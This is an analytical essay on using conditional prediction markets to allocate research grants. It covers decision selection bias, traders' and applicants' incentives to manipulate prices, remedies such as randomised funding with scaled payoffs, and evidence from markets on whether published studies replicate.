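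One reader objected that people who push an option into first place can't expect refunds. If a trader accidentally bids a coin up to 51 cents while believing it has a 40% chance of heads, and the market closes in five minutes, she should sell rather than conclude that somebody must know something good about the coin. On this view, prices may be wrong for options that are unlikely to win, but nobody should push an option into first place unless they think it belongs there.

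This is correct if no more information can arrive before the market closes. If more can arrive, traders may profit from keeping the wrong option in the lead. With r at 50%, a trader who buys B at 70 cents, knowing that B is already in the lead, expects to gain about 3 cents. She loses 11 cents on average if the market closes before any new information arrives, but her chance of winning 30 cents if traders learn that B always lands heads outweighs this.

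Dynomight also argued that no other payment formula could solve the problem. Suppose a trader pays x and receives f(x, y, z), where y is the final price and z is the outcome. The function f can be anything, except that she must get x back if y is below some threshold c.

Now consider two traders who both think there is a 50% chance that the price will end below c. They agree completely about what will happen if it ends above c, including that the project would then have a 0.7 chance of success. They disagree only about what a grant would achieve if the price ended below c, where one puts the chance of success at 0.1 and the other at 0.4. Overall, then, one thinks a grant would give the project a 0.40 chance of success and the other thinks 0.55. But since both get refunds below c, they have the same expected payment whatever f is, and will pay the same price. No formula can therefore make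 every trader pay what she thinks the project is worth. (Dynomight originally assumed only that the traders expect the same average outcome above c. A reader pointed out that the payment might depend on more than the average, so the corrected version requires them to agree about every combination of price and outcome.)

The proof relies on traders always being refunded below the threshold c, so it doesn't apply if the organiser sometimes honours those bets. Dynomight had already described such a scheme in 2022, in which a die determines whether a bet below the threshold counts, and the stakes are ten times larger if it does. The theorem also concerns the price of a single contract, whereas a funder mostly needs the best project to have the highest price. The coin example shows that the best project may not have the highest price, but not how often this would happen.

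### The coins on Manifold

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, set up a real market on the two coins, in which the truth about coin B would come out 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, traders quickly bid coin B up to around 90%. Another user created derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the price, but the gap remained.

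The traders knew they would learn the truth, so r was 100% and B should have cost $1 by the formula above. The price stopped slightly below that, but the traders otherwise did what Dynomight had predicted. The biased price did not lead to a bad decision, however, because once traders know which kind of coin B is, its price goes to nearly $1 or nearly nothing, and the organiser flips the right coin.

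Dynomight accepted this and proposed a version in which the bias would last until the close. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once, and if it is 2, the organiser reveals the truth about B. The two events are equally likely to come first, so r is 50% and B should trade at 74 cents while the market lasts. Half the time, the market closes before anyone learns the truth, and the organiser flips the wrong coin.

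According to the newsletter, the original experiment was artificial in three ways. Traders knew the exact odds for both coins, the organiser had scheduled a time to reveal information about one of them, and the market prices automatically determined which coin to flip. In the newsletter's view, the experiment, like gerrymandering in a republic, is a reason to design the system carefully rather than abandon it.

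The exact odds don't seem important, since they only make the mistake easy to see. A funder who was vaguely unsure about a project could make the same mistake without noticing. The objection to mechanical decisions is weak, because futarchy's supporters recommend deciding that way. The objection to the scheduled revelation is the strongest of the three, because the example does depend on it. But referees' reports and pilot results often arrive while a funder is still deciding, and a 4% chance of learning the truth was enough to put coin B ahead.

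In a later Manifold experiment, conditional markets picked the site's moves in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors against a user called Tumbles, who had to commit to each move before the betting began. Manifold won 4–3. The win isn't strong evidence for futarchy, since random play would have won half the time.

### Hanson's replies

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives his own example of how serious the bias can be. Traders know only that a company's share price with and without its chief executive lies within a certain range, while the board knows exactly where. On average over that range, the company would do better to dismiss him. But the board keeps him only when that is better for the company, and the average price in those cases is high enough to make keeping him look like the right choice. Hanson says he deliberately built a worst case, and when he varied the relationship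 between the two share prices, the market's advice was rarely wrong.

He argues that causal and conditional estimates differ only when the decision-maker uses information that the prices don't contain. One solution is to let people with this information trade. If the panel members in the grant example could trade, the price would move to 80 cents when the project was strong and 20 cents when it was weak. Either price would be a fair estimate of what the grant would achieve and could be correctly compared with the rival's 60 cents.

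For a research funder, though, this means letting reviewers bet on confidential proposals that they are about to vote on. Hanson also suggests giving traders the decision-maker's information, which here would mean publishing the reviews before the final round of trading. That seems easier to defend, but NIH plans to stop releasing its review scores.

Hanson accepts that the prices in both of Dynomight's coin markets are badly biased. He says that in both, information arrives after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. To avoid this, he prefers a clear decision time, announced in advance, with prices taken from just before it. He also recommends paying traders more for information shortly before the prices count, so that any news comes out in time.

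If the funder doesn't know when it will decide, Hanson would add the option of waiting. Each time the funder might decide, it would open markets on "A now", "B now" and "decide later". In the grant example, suppose the panel has not yet studied the project but will know next month whether it is strong. Funding it now has a 0.5 chance of success, funding the rival has 0.6, and waiting has 0.7, so the funder should wait unless the delay would be worse than losing a 0.1 chance of success. This seems like a good answer to the random closing date, but it requires new markets at every step, each with a good chance of ending in refunds, and few people may bother to trade in them.

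Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals the funder would otherwise accept, which he thinks would give good estimates of what happens without adoption. A reader asked whether bets would have to count only when the rejection was random, and the grant example suggests that they would. If all rejections count, the 5% rule raises the price of "succeeds, if not funded" only from 10 cents to about 11, because nearly all rejected projects are still weak. If only random rejections count, the price is 30 cents, which is how often strong projects succeed without a grant. Subtracting this from 80 cents gives 0.5, the true effect of funding on the projects the panel selects. The funder can use this to judge whether its grants do any good, but it doesn't correct the comparison with the rival. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes making 0.1% of decisions completely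 at random and cancelling the bets on the rest, which would remove the bias but leave traders with very little chance of being paid.

### When the prices themselves decide

Hanson's main remedy is to let the market decide, so that the decision can't depend on information traders lack. In January 2026 a critic argued that this doesn't work either, and that futarchy is "parasitic" on whatever it governs. The critic imagined a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would make the country slightly worse off. Traders may believe that such an extravagant proposal will pass only if the economy is strong. They would then expect the country to be richer if the proposal passes than if it fails, and prices would favour building the statue. Prices could likewise count against a useful bailout, because traders would take its approval as a sign of an approaching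 crisis.

The same could happen in research. Suppose a funder wants to maximise the number of useful findings in a field over ten years. The field will produce 100 in a good decade and 50 in a bad one, and both are equally likely. Someone proposes a new headquarters, which would use up money and reduce the number of findings by 5. Traders believe the headquarters has a 60% chance of approval if a good decade is coming, but only 40% if a bad one is.

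| | Chance of a good decade | Findings expected |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters approved | 60% | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 − 5 = 75 |
| Headquarters rejected | 40% | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 |

The price conditional on approving the headquarters is 5 findings higher than the price conditional on rejecting it, although the headquarters would cause a loss of 5. A trader who sold contracts on approval because she knew the building was wasteful would lose money on average. The bias is greatest when people are most uncertain about the field's future, which is also when a funder would most like help from a market.

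The critic also explains why traders might hold on to such a belief. A trader who has learned that a bad decade is coming would normally have to bet in both markets, even though one set of bets will be refunded. If everyone associates bad decades with rejection, she can use her money more efficiently by putting all of it into the market on rejection. The belief then becomes self-fulfilling, which economists call a sunspot equilibrium, and the field pays for the building while the traders keep their profits.

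The weakness of this argument is that the critic's model takes the 60% and 40% as given. If prices determine the decision, approval must depend on something in the prices. Suppose that just before the close, all traders can see that the market price implies a 50% chance of a good decade, and nobody knows anything more. Then they can't learn anything new about the decade from approval. They should expect 70 findings with the headquarters and 75 without it, so the funder will reject it.

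The criticism therefore holds only if some traders have information that prices don't reflect even at the close. This is plausible when few people trade, or when everyone waits until the last minute to avoid revealing what they know. Dynomight similarly worried that if people save their bids for the end, the market pools little information before then, even though someone who knows they are making the last trade has good reason to bid honestly.

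A funder could probably reduce the problem by also running an ordinary prediction market on how many findings the field will produce. A trader with bad news about the field could then sell in that market instead of using the news to bet on a building. Accepting or rejecting 5% of proposals at random would help much less because, as the critic points out, it would only change the 60% and 40% to 59.5% and 40.5%.

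The critic's only real-world evidence comes from markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s. Employees bet on whether customers would like various car features, and bets on a feature were refunded unless Ford paid for market research on it. Features with low and middling prices were overpriced. The critic suspects the traders reasoned that Ford would test a silly-sounding feature only if it knew something good about it. That could be right, but small markets often overprice long shots even without refunds, so it is hard to tell how much of the error the refunds caused.

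### Which grant rounds would have a large bias

In the original grant example, the panel could identify strong projects perfectly. Suppose instead that it is right with probability a, whether the project is strong or weak. A funded project is then strong with probability a, and the price of "succeeds, if funded" is 0.2 + 0.6a.

| How often the panel is right | Price if funded | Bias |
|---|---|---|
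| 50% (guessing) | 0.50 | none |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 67% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The project's conditional price reaches its rival's 0.6 once the panel is right two-thirds of the time. In general, the bias is the difference in success rates between strong and weak projects, multiplied by how far the panel's accuracy exceeds 50%. It will therefore be large for risky research that experts can judge well, and small for routine projects or when reviewers are mostly guessing. If NIH is right that its scores don't discriminate well between proposals, markets on its grants would have less of this bias than markets on the choices of a very perceptive panel, though a funder with such a panel also has less need of a market.

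The amount of bias depends on how much the panel knows that the traders don't. If proposals are confidential, traders may know almost nothing about the project. If the funder publishes the proposals and reviews, the panel's only extra information is what its members say to each other in the meeting. A funder who uses prices as advice should also expect more bias than one who follows them, because the panel will add its own opinions after the market closes.

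The timing of results also affects conditional prices. A project whose pilot results are due during the funding round is much like coin B, since traders can expect refunds if the results are bad. A project whose results will all arrive years later is more like coin A. If the funder reads the prices before the pilot results come out, it will tend to favour the first project over the second, even if the two are equally good. It can avoid this by waiting for the results, or by using prices for both projects from the day it decides.

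The false signals in the bronze bull example should be weaker when a funder has a fixed budget and must choose between similar projects. The funder will spend the money either way, so choosing project A over project B reveals little about whether the field is thriving. Measuring each project by its own results also helps, because a good decade for the whole field then has less effect on the price. The problem is worse if the funder is deciding whether to spend the money at all and measures success by the field's progress.

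Some funders could also limit bets to close decisions. Hanson has suggested this for elections, with bets that count only if the vote is nearly tied, so that the winner is close to random. A research funder could cancel all bets on a project unless its review score fell just above or below the funding cut-off. Projects on either side of the line should be similar, so the difference between a project's price if funded and its price if rejected would mostly reflect the effect of the grant. But traders would be pricing each project as a borderline case, so funders would learn little about how much a grant would help the proposals that reviewers liked best.

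## Incentives to mislead when prices decide who is funded

When prices decide who gets a grant, a trader can sometimes earn more by misstating her beliefs, even if she doesn't care who gets the money. Her bets on a project count only if the funder chooses it, and her trades influence that choice.

### How a neutral trader profits from the worse project

Suppose a funder gives a grant to whichever of two projects has the higher market price. Project A's price is 0.10, but one trader has read the proposal closely and knows that its real chance of success is 0.50. Project B's price is 0.60, which matches its real chance. The funder runs the markets with Hanson's logarithmic market maker and sets b, which fixes the size of the subsidy, at $10,000.

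If the trader corrects A's price to 0.50, B still has the higher price. The funder chooses B and refunds her bets on A, so she earns nothing for discovering that A was five times as promising as everyone thought. But if she pushes A's price to 0.61, A gets the grant and her bets count. Her expected profit is then

b × [0.5 × ln(0.61 ÷ 0.10) + 0.5 × ln(0.39 ÷ 0.90)],

or about 0.49b, which is $4,860. Pushing the price past 0.50 costs her about $250 on average, but otherwise she would not collect anything on the rest of the trade. The funder ends up with a 0.50 chance of success instead of 0.60.

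In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the option with the highest price always wins, no scoring rule can guarantee that honesty is a trader's best move. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market puts the first developer's chance of finishing on time at 60% and the second's at 80%, but an expert thinks the first developer's chance is really 70%. She can profit by pushing the second developer's price below 70%, so that the manager hires the first. The manager then refunds all bets on the second developer, so the expert loses no money by lying.

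In the grant example, the trader could likewise correct A to 0.50 and push B down to 0.49. She would have to put up about $2,000 for the second trade, but she would get it back, and her expected profit would rise to 0.51b.

Traders with bad news can also gain by misleading the market. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If she reports this, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing. She does better to report solar's chance truthfully but claim that wind is hopeless, so that the company invests in solar and pays her for predicting that it would probably not make a profit. In a grant round, someone who found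 a serious flaw in the leading proposal would likewise be paid for reporting it only if the proposal won anyway.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a report on a market-based system for group decisions, cites Othman and Sandholm's result as an example of why it is hard to use markets to make real decisions.

### Whether a later trader would put it right

The next informed trader may have no reason to correct the price. If A is at 0.61 and she sells it down to 0.50, B wins and she gets only a refund. To profit from A's inflated price, she has to keep A in the lead, either by selling it down to just above 0.60, which earns her about $40, or by pushing B down too.

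If the first trader instead put A ahead by pushing B down to 0.49, a later trader who knows what B is worth can buy it back up to 0.60. B then wins, so her bets count, and she makes about $240 on average at the first trader's expense. Pushing B down is therefore safe only for someone who expects to trade last. Hanson advises taking prices from just before a known decision time, which makes those last moments valuable. Closing the market at a random time would make them harder to exploit, but a random close also caused the bias in Dynomight's second coin market.

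Someone who wants B to win can undo either trick cheaply. With A at 0.61, raising B from 0.60 to 0.62 has an expected cost of about $8. But the first trader has an expected $4,860 at stake, so she will probably raise A again, and the grant may go to whichever side is willing to lose more money.

### A small chance for every project

Chen and colleagues found a way to make honest trading profitable. The funder gives every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices, and divides each trader's profit or loss on the chosen option by the chance it had. If an option with a 5% chance is chosen, the funder multiplies all profits and losses on it by 20.

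This works because the two chances cancel out. Suppose a trader would expect a profit of G on project A if her bets on it were certain to count. If A has a chance c of getting the grant, and her profit is divided by c when it does, she expects c × (G ÷ c), which is G. The same is true of every other project, so her total expected profit is the same as if she had traded in a separate prediction market on each project and all of them had paid out. She therefore no longer gains by influencing the decision.

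Suppose the funder chooses the project with the higher price 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time.

| What the trader does | Expected profit if the higher price always wins | Expected profit with a 5% chance and scaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects A to 0.50 | 0 | 0.511b |
| Pushes A to 0.61 | 0.486b | 0.486b |
| Corrects A to 0.50, pushes B to 0.49 | 0.511b | 0.486b |

Honesty is now her most profitable choice. If the decision were randomised without scaling the payoffs, misleading the market would still pay more, since she would expect 0.46b from pushing A's price to 0.61 and only 0.026b from correcting it to 0.50.

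Chen and colleagues compare the funder to a teaching assistant who only has time to mark one question on each exam. If students know which questions he is likely to mark, they will neglect the others. To mark fairly, he has to give every question some chance of being picked, and give more weight to the ones he was less likely to pick.

They also proved that the funder must give every project some chance of being funded if all traders are to have a reason to forecast honestly. Suppose two traders agree about every project except one that has no chance of being funded. Any given forecast has the same expected payment for both traders, so the same forecast is best for both. But their honest forecasts differ, so at least one of them has no reason to give hers.

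The scheme is expensive. If the trader honestly corrects A to 0.50, there is a 2.5% chance that A gets the grant and succeeds, in which case the funder owes her about $322,000. There is also a 2.5% chance that A gets the grant and fails, in which case she owes the funder about $118,000. Her expected profit is only $5,100. The payments grow as an option's chance of being funded shrinks, and if the funder lets that chance approach zero, its possible loss has no limit.

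A funder can instead start from its budget. For each project, it divides the most it could owe before scaling by its budget. The result is the smallest chance of funding the project can have without the scaled payout exceeding the budget. The project with the best price gets the remaining probability. If A's price has gone from 0.10 to 0.50, the most the funder could owe before scaling is about $16,000. With a budget of $200,000, it would give A an 8% chance and B the other 92%.

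The funder also sometimes has to fund the project it expects to do worse, though in this example the loss is small. A 5% chance of funding A instead of B reduces expected successes by 0.005 per round, whereas a manipulated decision reduces them by 0.1. Ignoring payments to traders, the lottery is worth having if more than 5% of rounds would otherwise fund the wrong project.

Random selection is harder to use with many applicants. Suppose 100 people apply for ten grants, and the funder awards nine by price and draws the tenth at random from the other 91 proposals. Each of those proposals has about a 1.1% chance of being drawn, so the funder has to multiply payoffs by 91.

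Chen and colleagues doubted that a manager would hire a developer she expected to be slower. Once the prices are known, the funder has a strong incentive to skip the lottery and fund the favourite, and if traders expect this, they again have an incentive to mislead. Holding the draw in public would help. Traders don't need to know each project's exact chance of being funded, as long as they believe that every project has a chance and that the funder will scale the payoffs correctly. At least one replication project has followed a randomised rule to choose which published experiments to repeat.

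The guarantee applies to a trader who considers each trade by itself. A trader who plans to trade again may still move a price the wrong way to mislead others and profit from them later. Ordinary prediction markets have this problem too.

### Other ways to pay for honest advice

Few people would trade if they could get a $118,000 bill years later. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, solve this by having traders pay in full for their contracts at the start. A contract on a project's success pays out only if the project gets the grant and succeeds. The payout is $1 divided by the project's chance of being chosen, so a contract on A pays $20 if A's chance was 5%. Traders get no refund for contracts on projects that don't get the grant.

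With b at $10,000, a trader who moves A's price from 0.10 to 0.50 buys about 22,000 contracts for $5,900. She has a 2.5% chance of receiving about $439,000 and otherwise loses everything she paid. Her expected profit is $5,100, as before, but she can never owe anything beyond what she has already paid. This is probably easier to explain to traders, though it would appeal more to people who like lotteries than to careful reviewers.

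The risk moves to the funder, which can't know in advance how much it might have to pay. A trader can buy a "yes" and a "no" contract on A together for $1, and the pair pays $20 if A gets the grant, whether A succeeds or not. The pair is a fair lottery ticket, and buying it doesn't affect the price, so traders can buy as many as they like. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest bringing in insurers to take the other side of these pairs. The funder could also limit its loss by buying contracts from the traders instead of selling to them, but the traders might then have to pay out instead.

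*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes removing the lottery by having traders predict something the funder will observe whichever project it chooses. For example, traders might bet on whether the funder's confidential report on each project is favourable. The reports settle all the bets, so traders gain nothing by changing the decision, and the funder can always choose the project that looks best. If the funder has no information of its own, it can get some from an adviser who receives a share of its profit, or from two experts whom it rewards for agreeing with each other. It has to penalise the experts if they agree blindly, for instance because both always give the same answer.

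In simulations of the first version, computer agents learned to choose about as well as a statistical model that had all their information. But Wang and Pfeiffer assume that the funder's information and the traders' are independent once the project's true quality is taken into account, and that nobody colludes. If reviewers share a prejudice against a kind of research, traders who know about it will earn money by predicting the prejudice.

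A noisy proxy also weakens the traders' incentives. If reports on projects were right two-thirds of the time, like the signals in the simulations, a project certain to succeed would have a two-thirds chance of a favourable report, and a hopeless project would have a one-third chance. A trader who corrected A's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.50 would then move the price only from 0.37 to 0.50, for an expected profit of 0.037b. That is about a fourteenth of what she would earn by betting directly on success, so the funder would need a b about fourteen times as large to pay her as much.

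The simplest alternative is to ask one expert which project to fund and pay her a share of the result. If a success is worth $1 million to the funder and the expert gets 1%, she expects $6,000 for recommending B and $5,000 for recommending A, so she recommends B. The funder can then follow her advice every time. Chen and colleagues proved that some payment rule of this kind exists for any funder that wants to maximise expected value. But they left open how to pay several experts who disagree, which is the problem a market is supposed to solve. The expert's incentive is also quite weak, since she would recommend A if helping a friend in A's laboratory were worth more than $1,000 to her.

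### Applicants and other interested traders

In a real grant round, many of the best-informed traders would be applicants, their colleagues or their rivals. Suppose everyone knows that proposal A has a 0.50 chance of success and proposal B has 0.60, and the market prices match. A's applicant, who wants a $300,000 grant, can push A's price to 0.61, above B's, at an expected cost of about $250.

Scaling the payoffs doesn't prevent this. Under the 95% rule, pushing up the price raises her chance of a grant from 5% to 95%, which is worth $270,000 to her if she values the grant at its full amount. To make the push cost that much, the funder would need to set b at about $11 million. If the market opened at 50%, the funder could then lose $7.5 million, before any scaling, to allocate one $300,000 grant.

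The funder therefore needs other traders to bet against the applicant. In an ordinary prediction market, they have a good reason to do so because they can win whatever she loses by distorting the price. But in a conditional market where the highest price wins, if a trader sells A back down to 0.50, the grant goes to B and the trader's bet is refunded, so the trader makes no profit. Scaled payoffs help because people who correct the price can expect to be paid whether or not they change the decision. They still need enough money to outbid someone who may get a grant.

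A funder could forbid applicants to trade, but it would struggle to identify their friends and former students. The ban would also exclude some of the people who know the most about the project.

*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) proposes a system for people who have both useful information and a stake in the decision. Participants first bet on each project's benefit to outsiders, with payoffs scaled as Chen and colleagues suggest. They then buy votes for the projects they prefer, and the total price rises with the square of the number of votes they buy. The votes and forecasts together determine each project's chance of being chosen.

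With two projects, the result approaches the best possible one as the total benefit grows relative to the largest benefit to any one participant. This might suit a town choosing between two parks, where nobody has much at stake. A grant round usually has a few applicants with a great deal at stake, so the guarantee is weaker unless the research would be worth many times more to the public than to the researchers.

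### Proposals designed to exploit the market

Applicants can also design proposals to exploit the market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how this could happen in organisations that issue tradable tokens and let conditional markets decide how to spend their money. In its examples, a proposal passes if traders expect the token to be worth at least 2% more with the proposal than without it.

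A consultant might ask an organisation for $1 million for work it doesn't need. Its token would be worth $1 if the proposal failed and 98 cents if it passed. The consultant keeps the price of tokens traded on the condition that the proposal passes at $1.02 by buying every one offered, overpaying by 4 cents each time. He would lose money overall only if other traders sold him more than 25 million tokens. If the proposal fails, he gets his money back.

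Another applicant asks for $300,000 for work that would cost him $180,000, and buys tokens to support their price. If he doesn't do the work, he will have overpaid by 3 cents a token. If traders sell him 4 million tokens, he would lose $120,000 that way, which is less than the work would cost, so he is better off taking the payment and doing nothing. If they sell him 10 million, he would lose $300,000, so he does the work, which makes the tokens worth what he paid.

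Vague proposals can also discourage opposition. A sceptic may think a proposal is probably bad but not bet against it, because the applicant might be hiding something valuable. Some applicants can also make threats. A laboratory that maintains a database used by a whole field could demand far too much money to keep it running and threaten to shut it down if refused. Traders would correctly predict that paying is better than losing the database. A funder known never to give in to threats might not receive any, but a market that compares outcomes with and without one payment can't account for the effect of that reputation.

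The post concludes that someone has to reject vague or threatening proposals before trading starts and make sure applicants do what they promised. But these reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's good ones. The organisation would prevent some attacks on the market, but it would have to trust a few people, which it was using a market to avoid.

A reader replied that traders would punish such proposals more heavily than the examples assume. If an organisation paid for one overpriced contract, he would expect more to follow and would cut his valuation of its tokens by 5–10% instead of 1–2%. He was told that each proposal faces the same 2% test, so it isn't clear why approving one would make the next more likely to pass. If enough traders reacted as he did, many of these proposals would still fail, whether or not the reaction was justified.

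The argument is less of a problem for an established research funder, which already has staff it trusts to check applications and monitor grants. Checking that a proposal is clear is also easier than predicting whether it will succeed. But the staff should screen proposals before the market opens. If they can reject proposals afterwards for reasons traders don't know, they bring back decision selection bias.

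### What traders did in experiments

The experimental evidence on manipulation is mixed. In a laboratory experiment that Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, some traders had an incentive to distort the price. The other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was as accurate as it was without manipulators. But in an experiment that Cary Deck and colleagues reported in 2013, manipulators misled people who relied on the prices.

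In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested Othman and Sandholm's neutral trader, which neither of the other experiments did. They used two urns of 100 balls, each containing either 32 or 68 black ones, and told participants how many black balls each urn held. Participants then traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn, and a computer used the prices to choose an urn. The participants had no stake in which urn it chose. Each person played eight rounds, and the average payment was about $2.50. The researchers excluded nearly half the applicants for failing a test on the rules.

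In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone with a logarithmic market maker, under one of four rules. In about half the rounds, a trader could gain by getting the worse urn chosen. In those rounds, the combined pricing error for the two urns was about 33 percentage points when the computer drew from both urns, and about 6 points larger when prices affected the decision. The difference was not significant in the other rounds.

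| How the computer chose | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer chose the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 17.4% | not applicable |
| At random | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Usually the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Teschner and colleagues concluded that a funder should choose the highest price, because randomising caused more bad decisions than manipulation did. But their randomised rule followed the prices much less closely than a rule that follows them 95% of the time. It also apparently didn't scale the payoffs, so it wasn't a full test of Chen and colleagues' remedy. If a 95% rule with scaled payoffs had brought the error in prices back down to between 17.4% and 18.9%, the computer would have chosen the worse urn 21–22% of the time, about as often as it did when it always followed the prices.

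In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, usually for two minutes a round, and the computer either chose at random or always chose the higher price. In rounds where manipulation could be profitable, the pricing error was 0.6 points smaller when the higher price always won, which was not a statistically significant difference. The standard error was 5 points, so the result is also consistent with an increase of 6 points, as in the first experiment. Teschner and colleagues say that adding a second trader eliminated manipulation. They may be right, since a partner can profit by restoring the better urn's price, but the experiment was too small to show even that two traders are much safer than one.

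Many participants also seem to have traded badly for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Even when they couldn't affect the decision and knew what was in both urns, the worse urn had the higher price more than one time in six. Professional traders might make fewer mistakes, but they would also be better at spotting chances to profit by misleading the market.

*How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), by Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, reports a much larger test on Manifold. They made random trades to shift the prices in 817 markets, then recorded the prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. A market on an obscure grant proposal would probably have few traders and no outside source, so it would be among the easier ones to manipulate. But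 Manifold uses play money, so its traders had less reason to correct a price than they would with thousands of dollars at stake.

The short experiments show that some people will distort a price for a few cents, and that other traders sometimes correct it. They give little evidence of how often this would happen in a grant round, where an applicant might gain $300,000 and have weeks to plan, and only a few people could tell that the price was wrong. A funder could find out more by copying Rasooly and Rozzi's method in a small trial. It would secretly pay someone to push up the prices of a few randomly chosen proposals, then check whether those prices had fallen back by the time it had to decide.

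## Evidence from markets on whether studies replicate

A research funder can rely on market prices only if traders can tell sound research from unsound. Most of the evidence on this comes from replication markets, in which people bet on whether a published result will hold up when other researchers repeat the study with new participants. The bets usually resolve within a year or two, by a criterion known in advance, so we can easily check how often the traders were right.

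### A puzzle about three genes

In an early laboratory experiment, *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*, Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009) had 124 people, mostly students from the Boston area, bet on an invented scientific problem: the order in which three genes activate one another. Participants traded contracts on the six possible orders in groups of six or seven, with $10 each to bet. Before each of seven rounds of trading, a test indicated whether one gene activates another. The tests missed a real link 30% of the time and reported a false one 12% of the time. If the first test indicated that A activates B, for instance, the chance of the order A, B, C rose from 17% to 37%, and the price of that contract should have risen too.

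When everyone saw each result at once, prices ended fairly close to the correct probabilities. When only one trader saw each result, prices ended further from the correct probabilities in all six markets. Three of those markets did worse than a simple average of the beliefs each trader should have formed from the results they saw. A price could be 10% when it should have been 90%. In another six markets, one trader saw each result a minute or two before everyone else. Prices in these markets were as accurate as when everyone saw each result at once, and traders still profited from seeing a result early, especially if it pointed to the right answer.

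This matters for Hanson's laboratories, which trade on a result before publishing it. The experiment suggests that their secrecy does little harm if they publish afterward, but that if they don't, other traders often can't work out from the price alone what they found. But publication in the experiment was automatic and took only minutes, whereas a real laboratory would choose whether and when to publish.

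### Four rounds of betting on published findings

Hanson's paper also inspired the first large replication markets. Marginal Revolution's *gambling can save science* (2015) quotes the economist Anna Dreber as saying "It blew us all away." In 2012 she and her colleagues contacted Brian Nosek, whose Reproducibility Project was repeating psychology experiments, and he agreed to add markets to it. They ran markets on 44 of the studies and published the results in 2015. Colin Camerer and colleagues later ran markets alongside two more projects, one repeating 18 laboratory experiments in economics and the other repeating 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. A fourth set of markets covered 24 findings from Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories repeated each psychology study.

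Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the four sets. Participants, mostly academics, first estimated each finding's chance of replicating in a survey. They then traded for up to two weeks using tokens, which the organisers later converted into money. A contract paid one token if the finding replicated, which usually meant a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. On average, each finding had about 72 survey answers from people who also traded, and 76 trades. In the table, a price of 50% or more counts as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

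| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 15 | 56% | 28 | 23 |
| Economics | 18 | 11 | 75% | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 11 | 64% | 18 | 16 |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 63% | 18 | 18 |
| All four | 103 | 50 | 63% | 75 | 68 |

The markets' predictions were correct for 73% of the findings, compared with 51% for predicting that every finding would fail to replicate. So researchers know something about which results to trust. But the markets' record was uneven, and in economics, predicting that every finding would replicate would have been as accurate as the market.

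Traders were also too optimistic, since the average price was 63% and only 49% of findings replicated. This made low prices more informative than high ones. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, but of the 72 priced higher, only 47 replicated. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) calls this a problem because it would be more useful to know which studies will replicate and don't need repeating. Still, a funder who refused to support work based on any finding priced below 50% would have avoided 28 of the 53 findings that failed and missed only 3 of the 50 that replicated.

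Some of the traders' optimism may have been justified. The replications in psychology and economics were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original study reported. But reported effects are often too large, and if the real effect was half the reported size, these replications would miss it more than 60% of the time. So some traders probably lost money betting on effects that were real. The *Nature* and *Science* project used larger samples to guard against this, and its market made the best predictions.

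### A survey and a rule of thumb

The survey was right about 68 findings, seven fewer than the markets, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gordon and colleagues also measured the average gap between forecast and outcome, counting a successful replication as 1 and a failed one as 0. The gap was 0.384 for the markets and 0.423 for the survey, a statistically significant difference.

However, forecasters can score better on that measure by exaggerating. If a finding has a 70% chance of replicating, a forecaster who says 70% will be off by 0.42 on average, while one who says 100% will be off by 0.30. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, so they had an advantage on this measure whether or not they contained more information. When Gordon and colleagues instead used the share of respondents who thought a finding would probably replicate, which also gives more extreme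 figures, the survey's error fell to 0.39.

The p-value in the original paper predicted replication about as accurately as the markets did. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the others 28% of the time. These rates imply that predicting success only for the first group would have been right about 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the markets. The threshold came from an earlier proposal for stricter statistical standards, so Gordon and colleagues didn't choose it to fit these results.

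Prices did contain more detail than this rule, and their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, against 0.46 for a simple split by p-value. The rule may also be less reliable from one set of studies to the next. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021) applied a similar rule to the psychology studies, and it was right about 18 of the 22 in the first batch but only 8 of the 19 in the second. But the rule takes seconds to apply, and traders were right no more often after two weeks of trading, even though they could read the papers and see the p-values.

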